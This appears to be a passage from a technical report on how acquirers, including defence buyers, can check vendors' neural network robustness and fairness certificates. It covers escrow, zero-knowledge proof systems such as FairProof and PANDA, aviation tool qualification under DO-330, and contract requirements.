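The simplest option is escrow, in which the vendor deposits the file with a third party, such as a test laboratory. The laboratory runs the proof checker on it with the acquirer's property files, then reports the hash and the list of accepted proofs. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) distinguishes auditing, in which the model's provider trusts the examiner with confidential material (in that case, training data), from certification, in which neither side trusts the other. Escrow is a form of auditing, so it works only if both sides can agree on a laboratory.

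*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) lists four weaknesses of third-party fairness audits. The result depends on a reference dataset, the auditor has to be trustworthy, details of the model may leak, and nothing guarantees that customers get the model that was audited. An acquirer can remove the dependence on a reference dataset by drawing its own inputs. It can check that it received the audited model by comparing hashes, but only if someone it trusts can read the model file on the device. If the vendor encrypts that file, the device needs a security chip that reports the hash in a form the vendor cannot fake.

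Zero-knowledge proofs, such as PANDA's, remove the need for the third party, because the vendor can prove a certificate correct for weights it has committed to but not revealed. The acquirer can choose the input and the radius, because both are part of the public statement.

FairProof, an early system of this kind, was designed for decisions such as loans, where a customer wants to know that sensitive features like race or sex did not affect the outcome. For each possible value of those features, the program computes how far the customer's other details can move before the decision might change. The certificate is the smallest of these distances. If they are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.3, the certificate is 0.25. Each distance is a robustness radius, so the method certifies robustness once for each possible value of the sensitive features.

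FairProof finds a radius by searching the regions into which a ReLU network divides its input space. Each region has flat boundaries, and the network is linear within it. The search starts in the region that contains the input and keeps crossing the nearest boundary until it reaches one where the label changes. The proof covers only the regions visited. Computing the exact distance to a piece of boundary requires a solver, and proving the solver's work would take a lot of computation, so FairProof uses the distance to the whole plane that contains the piece. In two dimensions, the distance from (0, 0) to the segment between (1, 1) and (1, 2) is about 1.41, but the line through that segment is only 1 away. Because the distance to the plane is never longer than the exact distance, the certified radius may be smaller than necessary but is still valid.

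On a standard dataset of German credit applicants, Yadav and colleagues needed an average of 1.17 minutes to produce each certificate, which was 43.5 kilobytes. But the networks were tiny, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Zhong and colleagues compared FairProof with PANDA after rebuilding a part of FairProof that its developers had not released.

| Network | System | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
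|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof's own example (8 and 2 neurons) | FairProof | 66 s | 0.02 s | 19 KB |
| FairProof's own example (8 and 2 neurons) | PANDA | 35 s | 1.2 s | 4 MB |
| Small MNIST network (20 neurons per hidden layer) | FairProof | no proof | – | – |
| Small MNIST network (20 neurons per hidden layer) | PANDA | 23 s | 1 s | 3 MB |

On the MNIST network, FairProof's preparation took 32 minutes. Four of the five proofs then ran for more than an hour without finishing, and the fifth exhausted 512 gigabytes of memory.

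The vendor would need about 19 hours on one core to produce a random sample of 300 certificates for PANDA's largest ReLU network, which has 2.9 million parameters. The acquirer would receive 5.1 gigabytes and check it in about 48 minutes. These amounts are manageable, and the vendor could spread its work over many cores.

The main weakness is PANDA's rounding, because Zhong and colleagues have not proved that their rounded conditions guarantee robustness even for the rounded network. The average drift from CROWN's bounds was close to zero for the large ReLU networks and 6.33% for the largest tanh network. It reached −12.6% on FairProof's example, for which they used 8-bit numbers instead of 14-bit ones. An acquirer could ask for a margin well above the measured drift, but no proof shows that this would be enough. Azkaban, another 2026 system that Zhong and colleagues describe, tracks the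 rounding error so that its guarantee provably still holds, but its proofs take longer to produce and are much larger.

The secrecy is also incomplete because PANDA reveals the number of layers and their sizes, although a vendor could add dummy layers to disguise them. PANDA applies the same set of checks to every neuron, since revealing which of several cases applied to each one would leak information about its range and therefore about the weights.

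*FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) reached a much larger scale, proving the fairness of a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The proof concerns the model as a whole and does not cover individual inputs. But one of the quantities it proves is the most a layer's weights can stretch their input, which Lipschitz-based robustness certifiers also need. Similar proofs might therefore work for those certifiers, on networks trained to suit them.

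A defence acquirer may need to keep its test pictures secret because they can reveal what its sensors see, but PANDA requires the vendor to know the input. Zhong and colleagues mention a method in which the two sides compute the bounds jointly, so that the vendor never sees the picture and the acquirer never sees the weights. This method assumes that the vendor follows the agreed procedure, so it does not protect the acquirer from a vendor that cheats, and outsiders cannot check the result afterwards.

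Secret weights also make it harder to tell which network is running. The acquirer knows that the committed network has the property, but cannot see whether the device runs that network. FairProof assumes a working commitment scheme and leaves its implementation to others. A vendor could prove for every answer that the committed weights produced it, but this would be far too slow for a camera that processes many pictures a second. Even with zero-knowledge certificates, an acquirer would probably need a trusted chip or an escrow laboratory to confirm which network the device runs.

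### Qualifying the tool or the checker

Civil aviation has faced a similar problem for longer. Aircraft makers use software tools to produce safety evidence, and regulators want to know that the tools work. The main guidance for airborne software is DO-178C. A supplement, DO-333, allows applicants to use formal methods (mathematical proof about software) as evidence. DO-330 covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is dependable enough for its purpose. European versions have their own numbers. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), lists all three documents.

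How much evidence a tool needs depends on what could go wrong if it failed. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that a tool's qualification level, from 1 (the strictest) to 5, depends on three criteria in DO-178C and on the level of the airborne software. According to *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards*, software level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for those whose failure would have minor effects.

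| Software level | Tool could put an error into the product | Tool could miss an error, and its result replaces other checks | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A neural network verifier does not change the network, so the first column does not apply. If the vendor uses its certificates alongside all the usual tests, the verifier falls under the last column. If the vendor argues that certified robustness makes some other tests unnecessary, the middle column applies, and the requirements rise for software at levels A and B. An acquirer outside aviation can also ask any vendor which tests it left out because of the certificates.

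At level 5, the applicant mainly has to state what the tool must do in its intended use and test that it does so. These tests are meant to catch honest mistakes and don't protect against a vendor that picks a network to trigger an untested fault. Qualification applies to a tool's use in a specific airborne system, so a vendor that calls its verifier "qualified" should state the system and the use.

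Formal methods tools had rarely gone through this process. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, the agency's Langley Research Center therefore commissioned a 2014–2016 study from the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa. The researchers simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a model checker. A model checker tries to prove that a system, such as a flight controller, can never reach a forbidden state. Like a neural network verifier, it can produce a counterexample when a property fails but has traditionally provided no evidence when it reports that the property holds.

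In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) compared two approaches. The first was to qualify Kind 2 itself, and they produced a full set of documents for this. The second was to have Kind 2 write a proof for each result and to qualify only the small program that checks the proofs. They found the second approach feasible.

In a 2015 talk, *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, Tinelli pointed out that such tools are complex and often depend on other organisations' tools. In the abstract, he called a model checker that proves every step unrealistic, because it would be too hard to build and its detailed proofs would be too large. As a compromise, he proposed verifying some components of the tool once and having others write proofs. According to *Proof Certificates*, in the Kind 2 documentation, Kind 2 can now attach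 a certificate to each property it proves, and a separate checker validates the certificate.

The second route would suit neural network verifiers even better, because they change quickly. New versions of the leading tools enter the competition every year, and each would need fresh evidence if the acquirer had to qualify the verifier itself. A proof checker can stay the same for years. Since the proof files come from the vendor, the checker's tests should include forged proofs as well as accidental errors. The acquirer also has to qualify the program that turns the network file into equations.

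DO-330 also allows for an acquirer that prefers to run a second verifier. Frédéric Pothon notes that it mentions dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative to qualifying a single tool. Specialists tried to write a joint paper on how to use dissimilar tools this way, but they could not agree and dropped the proposal. An applicant therefore has to make its own case that the two tools are different enough, which is difficult if the verifiers share a bound-propagation library.

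DO-178C predates the use of neural networks in aircraft. It expects engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do that for a trained weight. In their ForMuLA report of April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could help, using a network that predicts how much longer a piece of aircraft equipment will last. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aviation.

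### Military requirements and the contract

Military policy sets broad aims for testing AI. The January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the American directive on autonomous weapons, calls for rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests against adaptive adversaries. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to testing the safety, security and robustness of AI within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life. The British defence ministry's 2022 policy requires AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

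A robustness certificate can contribute to all three aims, but the aims are too general to specify what a vendor must deliver. An acquirer that wants checkable proofs should therefore require them in the contract, before the vendor chooses a network design. The vendor can then train a smaller network, or one that needs fewer splits to verify. If the acquirer asks for proofs only after training, the vendor may be unable to produce them.

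The contract should also name a published proof format, so that the acquirer can choose its own checker. It should allow the acquirer to pass the files to an independent laboratory. It should require new proofs whenever the weights change, and a new rounding analysis and replay whenever the chip or the software library changes. For a system updated monthly, the time needed to produce proofs may limit how often the vendor can retrain.

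None of this replaces the realistic tests in the American directive, because an adversary can paint a vehicle or hide it under branches, and a certificate for small brightness changes covers neither.
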